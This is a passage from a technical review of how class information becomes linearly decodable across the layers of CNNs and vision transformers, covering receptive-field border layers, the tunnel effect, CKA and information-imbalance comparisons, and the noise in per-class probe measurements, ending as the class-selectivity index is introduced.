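Most of the evidence so far comes from measuring trained networks, which shows the layer at which a class becomes readable but not why it becomes readable there. To find causes, researchers train several networks that differ in one respect and check whether that layer changes.

Yosinski and colleagues ran an early experiment to find where features become specific to the training task. They randomly split ImageNet's 1,000 classes into two halves and trained an eight-layer network on each. Then they copied and froze the first few layers of one network, added new layers on top, and trained these on the other half's classes. If the frozen features are general, the combined network should be as accurate as a network trained only on those classes, which got 62.5% of images right.

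Features from the first two layers transferred almost perfectly. Accuracy dropped slightly with three copied layers and more with four to seven, but the change of classes caused only part of the drop. As a control, Yosinski and colleagues froze the first few layers and retrained the rest on the same half of the classes. Accuracy still fell, most with four or five frozen layers, because neighbouring layers had adapted to one another during the original training and the new upper layers could not relearn how to work with the frozen ones. This effect caused most of the drop at layers 3 to 5, while task-specific features caused most of it at layers 6 and 7. The change from general to specific features is therefore spread over several layers.

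The drop is also larger when the two tasks differ more. By the last copied layer, it was about 8 percentage points between random halves of ImageNet and 25 points between man-made and natural objects. These tests measure performance on the whole task, so they can't show where the classes become readable. Later researchers measured that more directly by fitting linear probes to every layer of the networks they trained.

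### How much of the image a layer covers

One output of an early convolutional layer depends on only a few pixels, which are rarely enough to identify a cat. A layer's receptive field is the area of the input image that can influence one position in that layer. Richter, Schöning and colleagues (2021), in *Should You Go Deeper?*, calculate its width in pixels as

$$r_l = r_{l-1} + (k_l - 1)\, s_1 s_2 \cdots s_{l-1}$$

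Here $r_l$ is the receptive field of layer $l$, $k_l$ is the width of its kernel, and $s_1$ to $s_{l-1}$ are the strides of the earlier layers. A layer's stride is how many positions its kernel moves at each step. The calculation starts from a single pixel, so $r_0 = 1$. The product of the earlier strides is the distance in pixels between neighbouring positions in the layer's input, and it equals 1 for the first layer. A 3 × 3 convolution therefore widens the receptive field by 2 pixels at the start of a network but by 16 pixels after three pooling steps.

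For VGG-16, whose convolutions have a stride of 1 and whose pooling steps have a 2 × 2 window and a stride of 2, the formula gives these values:

| Step | Kernel width | Product of earlier strides | Receptive field after each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutions 1–2 | 3 | 1 | 3, 5 |
| Pooling | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Convolutions 3–4 | 3 | 2 | 10, 14 |
| Pooling | 2 | 2 | 16 |
| Convolutions 5–7 | 3 | 4 | 24, 32, 40 |
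| Pooling | 2 | 4 | 44 |
| Convolutions 8–10 | 3 | 8 | 60, 76, 92 |
| Pooling | 2 | 8 | 100 |
| Convolutions 11–13 | 3 | 16 | 132, 164, 196 |

CIFAR-10 images are 32 pixels wide. The receptive field is 32 pixels wide after convolution 6 and 40 after convolution 7, so convolution 8 is the first layer whose input has a receptive field larger than the image. Richter and colleagues call this the border layer. They suspected that a layer can improve the classification only if it combines new parts of the image at one position. If so, the border layer and every layer after it should contribute nothing.

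### Probe accuracy stops rising at the border layer

To test this, they trained VGG-11, VGG-13, VGG-16 and VGG-19 on CIFAR-10 and fitted a linear probe to each layer. In all four networks, probe accuracy rose through the layers before the border layer and then stopped rising. The formula puts the border at convolution 6 in VGG-11, 7 in VGG-13, and 8 in both VGG-16 and VGG-19. The last nine of VGG-19's 16 convolutions therefore don't improve the result.

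Richter and colleagues also measured each layer's saturation, the share of directions in activation space needed to account for 99% of the variation. Saturation was high before the border and low after it. They found the same pattern when they trained the networks on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs from 200 classes, with the images shrunk to 32 pixels.

Experiments that move the border layer are more convincing than a plateau in the same place in four similar networks, which could be a coincidence. In one experiment, the kernels of VGG-19 were spread out so that each covered a larger area with the same number of weights. This moved the border layer closer to the input, and probe accuracy also stopped rising earlier. In another, the skip connections were removed from ResNet-18, which shrinks its input much sooner than a VGG does. The plateau again began at the border layer.

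*Size Matters* (Richter, Byttner and colleagues, 2021) fitted a separate probe to each position of VGG-16's feature maps. In early layers, probes at the central positions identified the class most accurately, and probes at the corners, where receptive fields extend past the edge of the image, were the least accurate. By convolution 8, where the map has only 4 × 4 positions, probes at the four central positions already matched the accuracy of the whole network, and the outer positions caught up in later layers. After the border layer, then, the network mostly spreads existing class information to the rest of the map. A probe that averages the map may still improve during this stage, because the average includes the outer positions that are still catching up.

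MNIST was a partial exception. Probe accuracy almost levelled off well before the border layer and rose only very slightly between there and the border. Digits are easy to recognise even from raw pixels, so the middle layers could add little. The border layer marks where improvement ends in these networks, and a class may be decodable much earlier.

The plateau also suggests that a network could work without its last layers. In *Should You Go Deeper?*, Richter and colleagues replaced the border layer and everything after it with average pooling and a single classification layer, then trained each shortened network from scratch ten times. Test accuracy improved for every VGG, ResNet and multi-path network they tried.

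### Parallel paths and skip connections

In a network with parallel paths, a layer receives information through receptive fields of different sizes, so the border could depend on the smallest or the largest. To test this, Richter and colleagues built two networks in which every block adds the outputs of a path with 3 × 3 kernels and a path with 7 × 7 kernels. The border calculated from the largest receptive field, where the 7 × 7 path could already combine information from the whole image, had no visible effect on probe accuracy. Accuracy kept rising until the border calculated from the smallest, where the 3 × 3 path could do so too.

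A skip connection is also a path through the network, and it does not widen the receptive field. The smallest receptive field therefore grows much more slowly in a ResNet than in the same network without skip connections, so the border comes at a later layer. Richter and colleagues found that probe accuracy in ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 stopped rising at this border.

In *Size Matters*, Richter and colleagues describe the same behaviour differently because they ignored the skip connections when calculating the receptive field. This gives an earlier border, and they reported that ResNets keep improving well beyond it. The two papers differ only in which path defines the border. Removing the skip connections lowered ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 84.6% to 79.1%, so the additional layers that skip connections bring into use seem to help.

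Attention modules did not remove the limit, even though they rescale a layer's channels or positions using information from the whole image. Richter and colleagues added three types to ResNet-18, with and without skip connections, and the probe curves hardly changed.

### The same photographs at different sizes

If the receptive field matters only relative to image size, enlarging the image should move the plateau without any change to the network. *Size Matters* tests this by enlarging CIFAR-10 images, which adds pixels but no detail, and training ResNet-18 on each size.

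| Image width | Where probe accuracy rises | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 32 pixels | Mostly in the first two thirds of the network | 84.6% |
| 224 pixels | Most evenly across the network | 92.8% |
| 1,024 pixels | Mostly in the second half | 86.8% |

Every row has the same classes, photographs and number of weights, yet the layers where the classes become readable move from the front of the network to the back. This is strong evidence that the first layer where a class is readable does not depend on the network alone. Someone who probes the same ResNet-18 design on small and large copies of one dataset will find different first layers.

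The probe curve depends on the size of the object, not the number of pixels in the image. When Richter and colleagues placed each 32-pixel image at a random spot on a black canvas 160 pixels wide, VGG-16's probe curve looked much as it did for the original images. When they enlarged the image to fill the canvas, the curve rose in a very different pattern across the layers. They therefore doubt that their results would carry over to pictures with objects of many sizes.

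The effect on accuracy can be large. VGG-16 trained on ImageNet photographs shrunk to 32 pixels reached 15% of its accuracy at 224 pixels. Enlarging the shrunken photographs back to 224 pixels raised this to 66%, although it did not restore the lost detail.

Changing the network has a similar effect to changing the image. When Richter and colleagues removed early downsampling steps from ResNet-18, the receptive fields shrank to about a quarter of their size. Probe accuracy on CIFAR-10 then rose steadily through the whole network, and test accuracy went from 84.6% to 92.0%. The modified network needed about fourteen times as much computation per image.

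### The tunnel

In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) report a similar plateau but explain it without receptive fields. They argue that large networks split into two parts during training. The earlier layers make the classes linearly separable, and the later layers, called the tunnel, compress the resulting representations and add little accuracy. They define the start of the tunnel as the first layer where a linear probe reaches 95% of the network's final accuracy, or 98% under a stricter definition.

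They trained fully connected networks, VGGs and ResNets on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CINIC-10, a larger dataset that adds shrunken ImageNet photographs to CIFAR-10.

| Network | Dataset | Classes | Tunnel starts (95%) | Tunnel starts (98%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 13 layers | CIFAR-10 | 10 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-10 | 10 | Layer 7 | Layer 7 |
| VGG-19 | CINIC-10 | 10 | Layer 7 | Layer 7 |
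| VGG-19 | CIFAR-100 | 100 | Layer 8 | Layer 8 |
| ResNet-34 | CINIC-10 | 10 | Layer 17 | Layer 17 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-10 | 10 | Layer 20 | Layer 29 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-100 | 100 | Layer 29 | Layer 30 |

VGG-19's probe accuracy levels off sharply, so its results hardly depend on the threshold. In ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, raising the threshold by three percentage points moves the start by nine layers. By the paper's count, layer 29 is also the end of the network's next-to-last stage, so part of the remaining improvement may again be tied to a change in map size.

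The ResNets reached their plateau two layers earlier without skip connections. That agrees with Richter and colleagues' finding that skip connections bring later layers into use, although the shift is small.

### Depth, width and number of classes

Depth is easiest to study in fully connected networks, where every hidden layer can have the same size. Masarczyk and colleagues varied the number of layers from 6 to 12, and the tunnel always started at layer 4, so adding layers only made it longer. Similarly, Galanti and colleagues found that the effective depth of their convolutional networks hardly changed as the networks grew.

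Adding depth leaves the part of the network before the tunnel unchanged only in some designs. The tunnel starts at layer 7 in both VGG-16 and VGG-19, but the three extra convolutions in VGG-19 all come after layer 7, so this comparison does not test the effect of adding depth earlier. ResNet-34 adds blocks to every stage of ResNet-18, and the start of the tunnel moves from layer 13 to layer 20.

Width has a weaker effect. Masarczyk and colleagues multiplied the number of channels in each layer by a quarter, one or two:

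| Network | Quarter width | Normal width | Double width |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Layer 8 | Layer 7 | Layer 7 |
| VGG-19 | Layer 8 | Layer 7 | Layer 7 |
| ResNet-18 | Layer 15 | Layer 13 | Layer 13 |
| ResNet-34 | Layer 24 | Layer 20 | Layer 24 |

Going from quarter to normal width reduced the number of layers needed to separate the classes, but doubling the normal width changed nothing in three networks and delayed the tunnel in the fourth. Their conclusion that wider networks need fewer layers therefore holds only for the first step. Narrow layers may lack room for enough features, and once layers are wide enough, extra channels make no difference to where the tunnel starts.

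The start of the tunnel moves further in ResNet-34, from layer 20 on CIFAR-10 to layer 29 on CIFAR-100, but the datasets differ in more than the number of classes. CIFAR-100 has a tenth as many images per class, and many of its classes are closely related. When Masarczyk and colleagues trained ResNet-34 on subsets of CIFAR-100, the tunnel started at layer 30 with 30 classes and layer 31 with all 100, which suggests that the number of classes isn't the main cause of the shift between datasets. On CINIC-10, going from 5 classes to 10 moved the start from layer 9 to layer 17, but this also doubled the number of training images.

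Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, separated the effect of the number of classes from that of the number of images more carefully. They trained an 11-layer VGG on 10,000 photographs divided among 10, 50 or 100 classes, so that only the number of classes and the number of images per class changed. The tunnel was much weaker with more classes. Raising the number of images per class from 100 to 700, with 100 classes throughout, had a smaller effect. The number of classes therefore seems to matter in its own right, though they measured the tunnel differently, by accuracy on other datasets.

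### What the tunnel discards

Masarczyk and colleagues measured compression by numerical rank, roughly the number of independent directions in which a layer's activations vary. They calculated the covariance matrix of the activations and counted the singular values larger than a thousandth of the largest one. In the tunnels of the fully connected networks and VGGs trained on CIFAR-10, the rank fell to about ten, the number of classes. The activations for images of each class moved closer to their average, and the class averages moved further apart, much as in neural collapse.

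This compression begins early in training. In VGG-19, the rank of the deeper layers collapsed to near the number of classes within the first 75 training steps, long before the network had learned to classify well, and stayed there. The low rank is therefore not just a late refinement of classes the network has already separated.

To see what the compression removes, they fitted new probes for ten classes of CIFAR-100 to networks trained on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on these new classes usually peaked at the last layer before the tunnel and then fell. In VGG-19, the fall began around layer 7 for all the other datasets they tried. It was mildest for STL-10, which shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10. In a ResNet-50 that Goyal and colleagues trained on scenes, accuracy on ImageNet classes fell similarly in the last stage.

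The tunnel therefore has much the same effect as shrinking the nuisance axes in the earlier example with cats and cars. It brings images of one class close together but barely changes probe accuracy.

The tunnel layers still matter to a trained network, even though probe accuracy plateaus there. Their weights changed less during training than those of earlier layers, but when Masarczyk and colleagues reset them to their starting values, the network became much less accurate. The layers on either side had presumably adapted to them, as in Yosinski and colleagues' control. However, a VGG-19 trained with fewer convolutions from the beginning was about as accurate as the full network, unless it was shorter than the part before the original tunnel.

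The evidence conflicts on whether a tunnel is specific to its classes. Masarczyk and colleagues trained VGG-19 on five CIFAR-10 classes, saved a copy, and continued training on the other five. They then combined the early layers of the saved copy with the tunnel of the network trained further. Harun and colleagues repeated the test with ResNet-18 and two sets of 50 classes from ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

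| Network and images | Accuracy on the first classes, own tunnel | With the tunnel from the other classes |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 92.0% | 92.5% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet-100 at 32 pixels | 64.0% | 37.6% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet-100 at 224 pixels | 74.4% | 54.3% |

In the CIFAR-10 network, the tunnel worked equally well for classes it had not been trained on last, so everything that distinguished the two sets was in the earlier layers. This reverses the usual view that early layers are general and late ones specific. In the ImageNet-100 networks, the late layers clearly contained something specific to their classes. The number of classes could explain the difference, since when Masarczyk and colleagues split the classes unequally, a tunnel last trained on three classes worked poorly for seven. But the two studies also used different architectures, so the cause remains uncertain.

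### Receptive field or difficulty of the task

Richter and colleagues and Masarczyk and colleagues found nearly the same layer in VGG-19 on CIFAR-10, though neither paper makes the comparison. Masarczyk and colleagues count 16 convolutional and three fully connected layers, which makes their layer 7 the seventh convolution. Richter and colleagues' border layer is the eighth, the first that should add nothing. Both therefore make the seventh convolution the last to contribute much. (The match may be off by one, because the text of *The Tunnel Effect* places the end of the useful part at "around" layer 8 while its table has 7.)

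Enlarging photographs from 32 to 1,024 pixels moves most of the improvement to the second half of ResNet-18 without adding classes, detail or weights. Masarczyk and colleagues attribute the plateau to spare capacity, meaning that a network uses as many layers as its task needs and the rest become a tunnel, but that can't explain this shift. The effect of spreading out the kernels in VGG-19 is also hard to explain by capacity, since the number of weights stayed the same.

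Receptive fields can't be the whole explanation either. Every unit in the first layer of a fully connected network receives input from the entire image, so receptive fields would put the border at layer 2, but the tunnel starts at layer 4. The formula also contains nothing about the classes, so it can't explain why ResNet-34 needs more layers for CIFAR-100 than for CIFAR-10.

Harun and colleagues' experiments provide evidence for both sides. In an 11-layer VGG trained on ImageNet-100 at 32 pixels, the tunnel ran from layer 7 to layer 10. It disappeared when they removed the first two pooling steps. They describe this change as shrinking the image less, but Richter and colleagues' formula predicts both results. The formula puts the border layer at convolution 7 when the network has all its pooling steps. Without the first two, the input to the last convolution has a receptive field of exactly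 32 pixels, so there is no border layer.

The formula is less accurate for their 17-layer VGG, which has the same 16 convolutions as VGG-19. At 32 pixels, it predicts a border at convolution 8, and accuracy on other datasets started to fall at layer 9. But the probe for the training classes didn't reach 95% of its final accuracy until layer 14. At 224 pixels, no convolution's input has a receptive field larger than the image, yet layers 13 to 16 formed a tunnel by Harun and colleagues' measure.

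The layer 14 result is hard to reconcile with the plateau that Richter and colleagues saw at the border on TinyImageNet, which has twice as many classes. One reason may be that Harun and colleagues averaged each map down to 2 × 2 positions before fitting the probe, while Richter and colleagues kept up to 4 × 4. After the border, the network is still spreading class information across the map, so coarser averaging would make accuracy appear to rise for longer. The two groups also trained their networks differently, and Richter and colleagues judged the plateau from curves without a fixed threshold.

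The two explanations are compatible if the receptive field determines how early a layer can combine evidence from the whole object, and the difficulty of the task determines how many further steps the network needs to separate the classes. A VGG seems to need few further steps for CIFAR-10, so the border layer is a good predictor there. For harder classes, probe accuracy can keep improving after the border layer, while for MNIST it almost stops improving before that layer. A direct test would vary image size and number of classes together while tracking the layer at which probes cross a fixed threshold, but no study has done this.

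### Whether the tunnel survives at ImageNet scale

Harun and colleagues designed their study to find out whether the tunnel is peculiar to small images and few classes. They trained 64 networks and fitted 8,604 linear probes. Because they considered the 95% threshold misleading, they measured how much accuracy on other datasets survives to the end:

$$r = 100 \times \frac{a_p}{a_m}$$

Here $a_m$ is the probe accuracy on another dataset at the layer where it is highest, and $a_p$ is the accuracy at the last layer before the output. A value of 100 means there is no tunnel. Of the 64 networks, 39 kept less than 80% of their best-layer accuracy on average, which Harun and colleagues call a strong tunnel, and four had essentially no tunnel.

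More varied training images weakened the tunnel. Random cropping and flipping raised the average share kept from 64% to 78%, and in one convolutional network this moved the start of the tunnel from layer 14 to layer 22. VGGs trained on CIFAR-100 kept 73%, while the same designs trained on CIFAR-10 kept 36%. Greater depth strengthened the tunnel. The 11-layer VGG kept 89%, and the 17-layer one kept 69%.

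Image size affected this measure less than the probe curves in *Size Matters* suggest. Going from 32 to 64 pixels had no detectable effect on the share kept, and going to 224 had a small effect. Accuracy improved a great deal, both for the training classes and for other datasets, but $r$ does not reflect this because its formula divides by the best layer's accuracy.

They then tested eight published networks trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Most kept more than 95%, including two versions of ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design. The exceptions were two copies of ResNet-50. The copy trained with class labels kept 82% on average but only 37% on a dataset of aircraft models. Harun and colleagues conclude that the tunnel is not universal and should vanish when the training images are varied enough. The published networks differed in training method as well as architecture, so this part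 of the study can't show why ResNet-50 differed.

A network can lose accuracy on other datasets while its probes for the training classes are still improving, as ResNet-50 appears to. In measurements by Alain and Bengio and by Goyal and colleagues, its probes reached 95% of their final accuracy only in the last stage. ResNet-50 therefore has little or no tunnel on ImageNet by Masarczyk and colleagues' original definition, although Harun and colleagues found a weak one.

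Receptive fields may explain the late rise in VGGs. At the usual input size of 224 pixels, neither VGG-16 nor VGG-19 has a border layer among its convolutions, so every convolution can still combine new parts of the image. This is consistent with Doimo and colleagues' finding that ImageNet classes in VGG-19 formed separate groups mainly in the fully connected layers at the end. On CIFAR-10, classes are already mostly readable by the seventh convolution of the same design. Results from small images are therefore a poor guide to where classes become readable in networks trained on ImageNet.

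More recently, *Unpacking Softmax* (2025) reports that engineers can adjust compression by changing the softmax temperature, a number that divides the logits before the softmax step. The temperature directly controls the size of the logits, and so how compact the representations become. The rank of the representations can fall far below the number of classes, which would not happen under full neural collapse. Changing the temperature can improve performance on other data or allow a smaller network. Since the temperature alters neither the receptive fields nor the number of weights, the strength of the compression can't depend on architecture alone.

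*Simplifying Neural Networks During Training* (2026) uses the tunnel to shorten networks before training ends. After each epoch, its method measures how well every layer separates the classes and simplifies only the final layers, where redundancy is most likely. A fixed rule such as the border layer requires no training, but it can't account for how hard the classes are to tell apart.

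## Comparing published convolutional networks and transformers

Training new networks to isolate one cause is expensive at ImageNet scale, so researchers often compare models that other groups have already trained and published. These comparisons cover larger and newer designs than the experiments in the previous section, but published models tend to differ in architecture, training data, objective and size all at once. A comparison from January 2026, for example, concentrated on four types:

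| Model | Architecture | Weights | Training objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | Convolutional | 29 to 350 million | Predict the class label |
| ViT | Transformer | 6 to 304 million | Predict the class label |
| DINOv2 | Transformer | 1.1 billion | Without labels, match the output of a slowly updated copy of itself |
| iGPT | Transformer | 1.4 billion | Predict the next pixel |

*A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) introduced ConvNeXt. According to *Slimmable ConvNeXt* (2026), each block applies a 7 × 7 kernel to every channel separately, then mixes the channels at each position and adds its input to the result through a skip connection. The blocks form four stages, and a separate layer between stages halves the map's width and height. The smallest version has 18 blocks, and the next two have 36 each.

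A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and represents each one as a vector, called a token. Attention lets every token take in information from all the others, even in the first block, so the receptive-field limit on early convolutional layers does not apply. Many versions add a class token, which does not represent a patch, and use it to make the final prediction.

### ResNets change in stages, transformers more evenly

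Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, compared two ResNets with several ViTs using centred kernel alignment (CKA). For each layer, the method makes a table of the dot products between every two images' activation vectors. It centres the tables of two layers, giving $K'$ and $L'$, and measures how well they match:

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K'_{ij} L'_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K'^2_{ij}}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} L'^2_{ij}}}$$

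A value of 1 means that the two layers agree completely about which images are alike, apart from overall scale.

The ResNets' layers fell into an early group and a late group with little similarity between them, while the ViTs' layers were fairly similar throughout. About 60 of the lowest layers in ResNet-50 resembled only about 25 of the lowest in a ViT, counting each step inside a block as a layer. Skip connections explain much of the similarity across the ViTs' layers. When Raghu and colleagues trained ViTs without the skip connections in one block, the layers before that block had little in common with those after it.

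Even so, a class becomes readable gradually in a ViT. *Layer by Layer* (2025), a study mostly about language models, found that linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet kept rising towards the final layers of a ViT trained on class labels.

Raghu and colleagues also fitted linear probes, using ten labelled images per ImageNet class. When all the networks were pretrained on JFT-300M, a much larger image collection, probes were far more accurate on the middle layers of the larger ViTs than on those of the ResNets. But when the same large ViT architectures were trained only on ImageNet, probe accuracy in their middle layers was about 30 percentage points lower. Training data can therefore change probe accuracy substantially even when the architecture stays the same.

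Some of the apparent contrast also depends on whether the network classifies from a class token or from an average over positions. In ResNet-50, probes on single map positions did poorly in early layers and much better near the end, while in a ViT with a class token, probes on single patches did poorly even in late layers. Results for a ViT that averaged its patches were much like those for the ResNet, so this difference comes more from the final readout than from attention.

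Raghu and colleagues also tried keeping more location information from the ResNets' early layers, and found that their probes improved only very slightly over simple average pooling. Goyal and colleagues' results had suggested a much larger effect. Raghu and colleagues' probes had just ten training images per class, which may be too few for a probe to use the extra values.

### Measuring how neighbourhoods change

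The January 2026 comparison relied on information imbalance, a measure that Glielmo, Zeni and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking the information content of distance measures*, developed for data of any kind. Take $N$ images and two layers, $A$ and $B$. For each image $i$, rank all the others by distance in each layer, so that $r^A_{ij} = 1$ if image $j$ is the nearest to $i$ in layer $A$. The information imbalance from $A$ to $B$ is

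$$\Delta(A \to B) = \frac{2}{N}\,\big\langle r^B_{ij} \;\big|\; r^A_{ij} = 1 \big\rangle$$

The angle brackets stand for the average rank in $B$ of the images that are nearest neighbours in $A$. With 10,000 images, an average rank of 50 gives an imbalance of 0.01, which means $A$ predicts $B$'s neighbourhoods very well. If the two layers are unrelated, the average rank is about 5,000 and the imbalance is about 1.

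The measure can differ by direction. Glielmo and colleagues give the example of points described by two coordinates, $x$ and $y$. Points that are close in both coordinates are also close in $x$ alone, but points that are close in $x$ may be far apart in $y$.

In the transformers, imbalance grew smoothly with the distance between layers. ConvNeXt was irregular, because some adjacent layers predicted each other's neighbourhoods well and others poorly. In the three smallest ConvNeXts, imbalance changed abruptly by up to 0.9 on a scale of 0 to 1. Their early and late layers resembled only the nearest layer, while the middle layers resembled one another but were very different from the first and last ten.

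Using too few images could make the results irregular, so the researchers repeated the measurement on samples of increasing size. The variation between samples stopped falling after about 10,000 images. ConvNeXt was the least smooth model at every size, and by 100,000 images the sample size no longer affected smoothness. This is good evidence that ConvNeXt's neighbourhoods do change irregularly.

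Information imbalance is weaker evidence about classes because it does not use the labels. If the nearest neighbour of a husky image changes from one husky image to another, the imbalance can rise while the layer's class information stays the same.

The irregularity also does not seem to be common to all convolutional networks. In Doimo and colleagues' ResNet-152, neighbourhoods mostly changed little from one layer to the next until the late jump. VGG-19 falls in between. *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* used information imbalance to compare its layers with those of CLIP, a transformer trained to match images with captions. CLIP changed smoothly, while VGG-19 had occasional breaks that the study attributes to pooling, which shrinks the feature maps. ConvNeXt shrinks its maps only three times after its first layer, so shrinking alone could account for only a few breaks.

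### A class that appears, disappears and returns

The January comparison tested whether class information was also irregular. It fitted a separate linear probe for each ImageNet class at every layer to predict whether an image belonged to that class. It measured a class's roughness as the standard deviation of the changes in probe accuracy from one layer to the next. If accuracy rises by the same amount at every layer, the roughness is zero, however large that amount is.

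For bloodhounds in iGPT, accuracy generally rose with depth, apart from two small dips, and roughness was 0.080. Pizza in ConvNeXt was an extreme case, with a roughness of 0.395. Accuracy reached 100% early, fell to 50% for a few layers, and then repeatedly spiked to 50% or 100%. Across all classes, roughness was lowest in iGPT and ViT, while ConvNeXt had a much wider spread and more classes with rough curves. Different classes were also easiest to identify at different ConvNeXt layers, and the researchers concluded that its layers specialise in different subjects.

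If a class can disappear again, there are two reasonable definitions of its first layer. Let $a_l$ be the probe's accuracy at layer $l$ and $\tau$ the chosen threshold:

$$l_{\text{first}} = \min\{\,l : a_l \ge \tau\,\} \qquad l_{\text{stable}} = \min\{\,l : a_m \ge \tau \text{ for all } m \ge l\,\}$$

$l_{\text{first}}$ and $l_{\text{stable}}$ are the same layer whenever accuracy only rises with depth. For pizza in ConvNeXt, $l_{\text{first}}$ is early and $l_{\text{stable}}$ is much later, if it exists at all. Cutting off the network at the first peak would give a good pizza detector, but keeping a few more layers might give a poor one. Among earlier measures, effective depth and the start of the tunnel use the first layer that passes a threshold, while Baldock and colleagues' prediction depth requires every later layer to agree.

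Large drops are surprising in a network with skip connections, because class information in a block's input $x$ reaches the output $x + F(x)$ unless $F(x)$ cancels or outweighs it. A probe on $F(x)$ alone could show a drop even though the class remains readable in the block's output. Raghu and colleagues saw a similar effect in ResNet-50, where receptive fields seemed to shrink at blocks 4, 8 and 14 when measured before the skip connection was added, but not after.

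### Five test photographs per class

The researchers trained the probes on ImageNet's validation set, which had not been used to train the classification models, and held out 10% of it for testing. According to Russakovsky and colleagues, this set has 50,000 images, 50 for each class. The test therefore used 5,000 images, an average of five per class.

The reported accuracy can't be the share of all 5,000 images that a probe classified correctly, because a probe that always answered "not pizza" would score 99.9%. A figure of 50% makes sense only if accuracy was measured on the pizza photographs alone or on a small test set balanced with other images. With five pizza photographs, the score would move in steps of 20 points, so it could never be exactly 50%. But if the held-out images were drawn at random, about 8% of classes would have only two images, and their only possible scores would be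 0%, 50% and 100%, which fits the pizza curve.

A simple model shows how much roughness could come from the small test set. Suppose a probe has the same probability $p$ of recognising each of $n$ test photographs at every layer, and that its mistakes at different layers are independent. Nothing about the class changes with depth, yet the expected roughness is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}$$

| Test photographs of the class | Roughness if $p = 0.5$ | Roughness if $p = 0.75$ |
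|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

A roughness of 0.395 would be ordinary with two or three photographs. It is high for five, but pizza was an extreme example from a thousand classes. With five photographs and $p = 0.75$, about one in six pairs of adjacent layers would have one layer at 100% and the other at 60% or lower. With two photographs, about four in ten pairs would have one layer at 100% and the other at 50%.

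Noise also makes the two definitions of "first" yield different layers. With five photographs, $p = 0.75$ and a threshold of 100%, a probe would first pass at about the fourth layer on average, but it would fail at the last layer about three times in four. The class would seem to appear early and then disappear, even though every layer was equally good.

The model probably overestimates the noise, because the same photographs test every layer and a pizza photograph that is hard to classify at one layer is likely to be hard at the others. It also can't fully explain why ConvNeXt's scores varied more from layer to layer than those of ViT and iGPT, whose probes were tested on equally few images. The small test set probably magnified a real difference between the networks. When adjacent layers are nearly the same, their probes tend to make the same mistakes, so the score barely changes. ConvNeXt's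 layers differ more, so their probes are more likely to make different mistakes.

The researchers checked the effect of sample size on neighbourhoods but not on these probes. When they fitted ordinary probes for all the classes of CIFAR-100, Food-101 (photographs of dishes) and STL-10, ConvNeXt's accuracy improved gradually with depth. This doesn't settle the matter, since averaging over classes would smooth out both noise and specialisation. The finding that different classes peak at different layers is also inconclusive, because with five photographs the best layer would vary by chance.

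Repeating the fit ten times, with a different tenth of the images held out each time, would test each class on all 50 photographs. ConvNeXt's irregular neighbourhoods are well supported, but the claim that a class can become unreadable and then readable again is not well supported without this test.

### Separating architecture from training

The January comparison also included ConvNeXts trained with the method of DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2 that uses much more data. Together with the other models, they allow a rough comparison of how architecture and training affect the smoothness of neighbourhoods:

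| Architecture | Trained on class labels | Trained with the DINOv3 method |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | Irregular | Smoother, but less smooth than the transformers |
| Vision transformer | Smooth | Smooth |

The transformers are smoother under both kinds of training, which suggests that architecture matters. But changing how ConvNeXt is trained also makes a large difference, so convolution alone can't explain the irregularity. ConvNeXt V2, which is trained to fill in hidden parts of images and has an extra normalisation step, was also smoother than the larger original ConvNeXts. The researchers say that further tests are needed to determine whether the amount of data or the training objective is responsible. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* describes label-trained ConvNeXts that differ in their data too, some trained on the usual 1.2 million ImageNet photographs and others trained first on about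 14 million.

In *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?*, Sharon and Dar (2024) trained a ResNet-18 and a ViT on the same small images, mainly from CIFAR-10, to control for training data. They fitted linear probes to each layer at many points during training and measured how often probes from the same layer at two different epochs predicted the same class. The test inputs were 2,500 points from each of 500 planes in image space, with each plane passing through three training images.

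The ViT's layers changed in step with one another during training, while the ResNet's layers followed different schedules. This contrast is real, but it describes how each layer changed over time and doesn't show whether class information changes smoothly from one layer to the next. The results also depended on the optimiser, the rule that updates the weights. Under Adam, the ResNet's first layer moved back towards its random starting state once the network had fitted all its training images. Sharon and Dar did not see this under plain stochastic gradient descent.

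The training objective has its clearest effect at the end of a network. *Layer by Layer* fitted probes to five vision transformers trained with different objectives. In four of them, including two trained to fill in hidden patches, accuracy rose until the final layers. In the fifth, AIM, which is trained to predict each patch from the ones before it, accuracy peaked in the middle. iGPT is trained to predict pixels in a similar way, and it was the exception in *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models*, where its middle layer was the best for classifying textures. In a network trained to output pixels, fine local detail is probably more useful in the last layers than class information.

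The January comparison illustrates this with a photograph of geese on grass and its nearest neighbours among 100,000 images. In the early layers of all four models, the neighbours were lawns and animals with matching background colours. By the middle layers, DINOv2's neighbours were all birds, while the other models' neighbours still included other animals. In the final layers, the neighbours were the right species in ConvNeXt, ViT and DINOv2, but not in iGPT.

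## Units that prefer one class

The methods described so far measure a whole layer at once. To study individual units, researchers most often use the class selectivity index, which Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) adapted from neuroscience in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*.

### How the index works

For each image, Morcos and colleagues average the unit's activation over its map. They then average these values over all the images of each class and compare the class with the highest average with all the others:

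$$\text{SI} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

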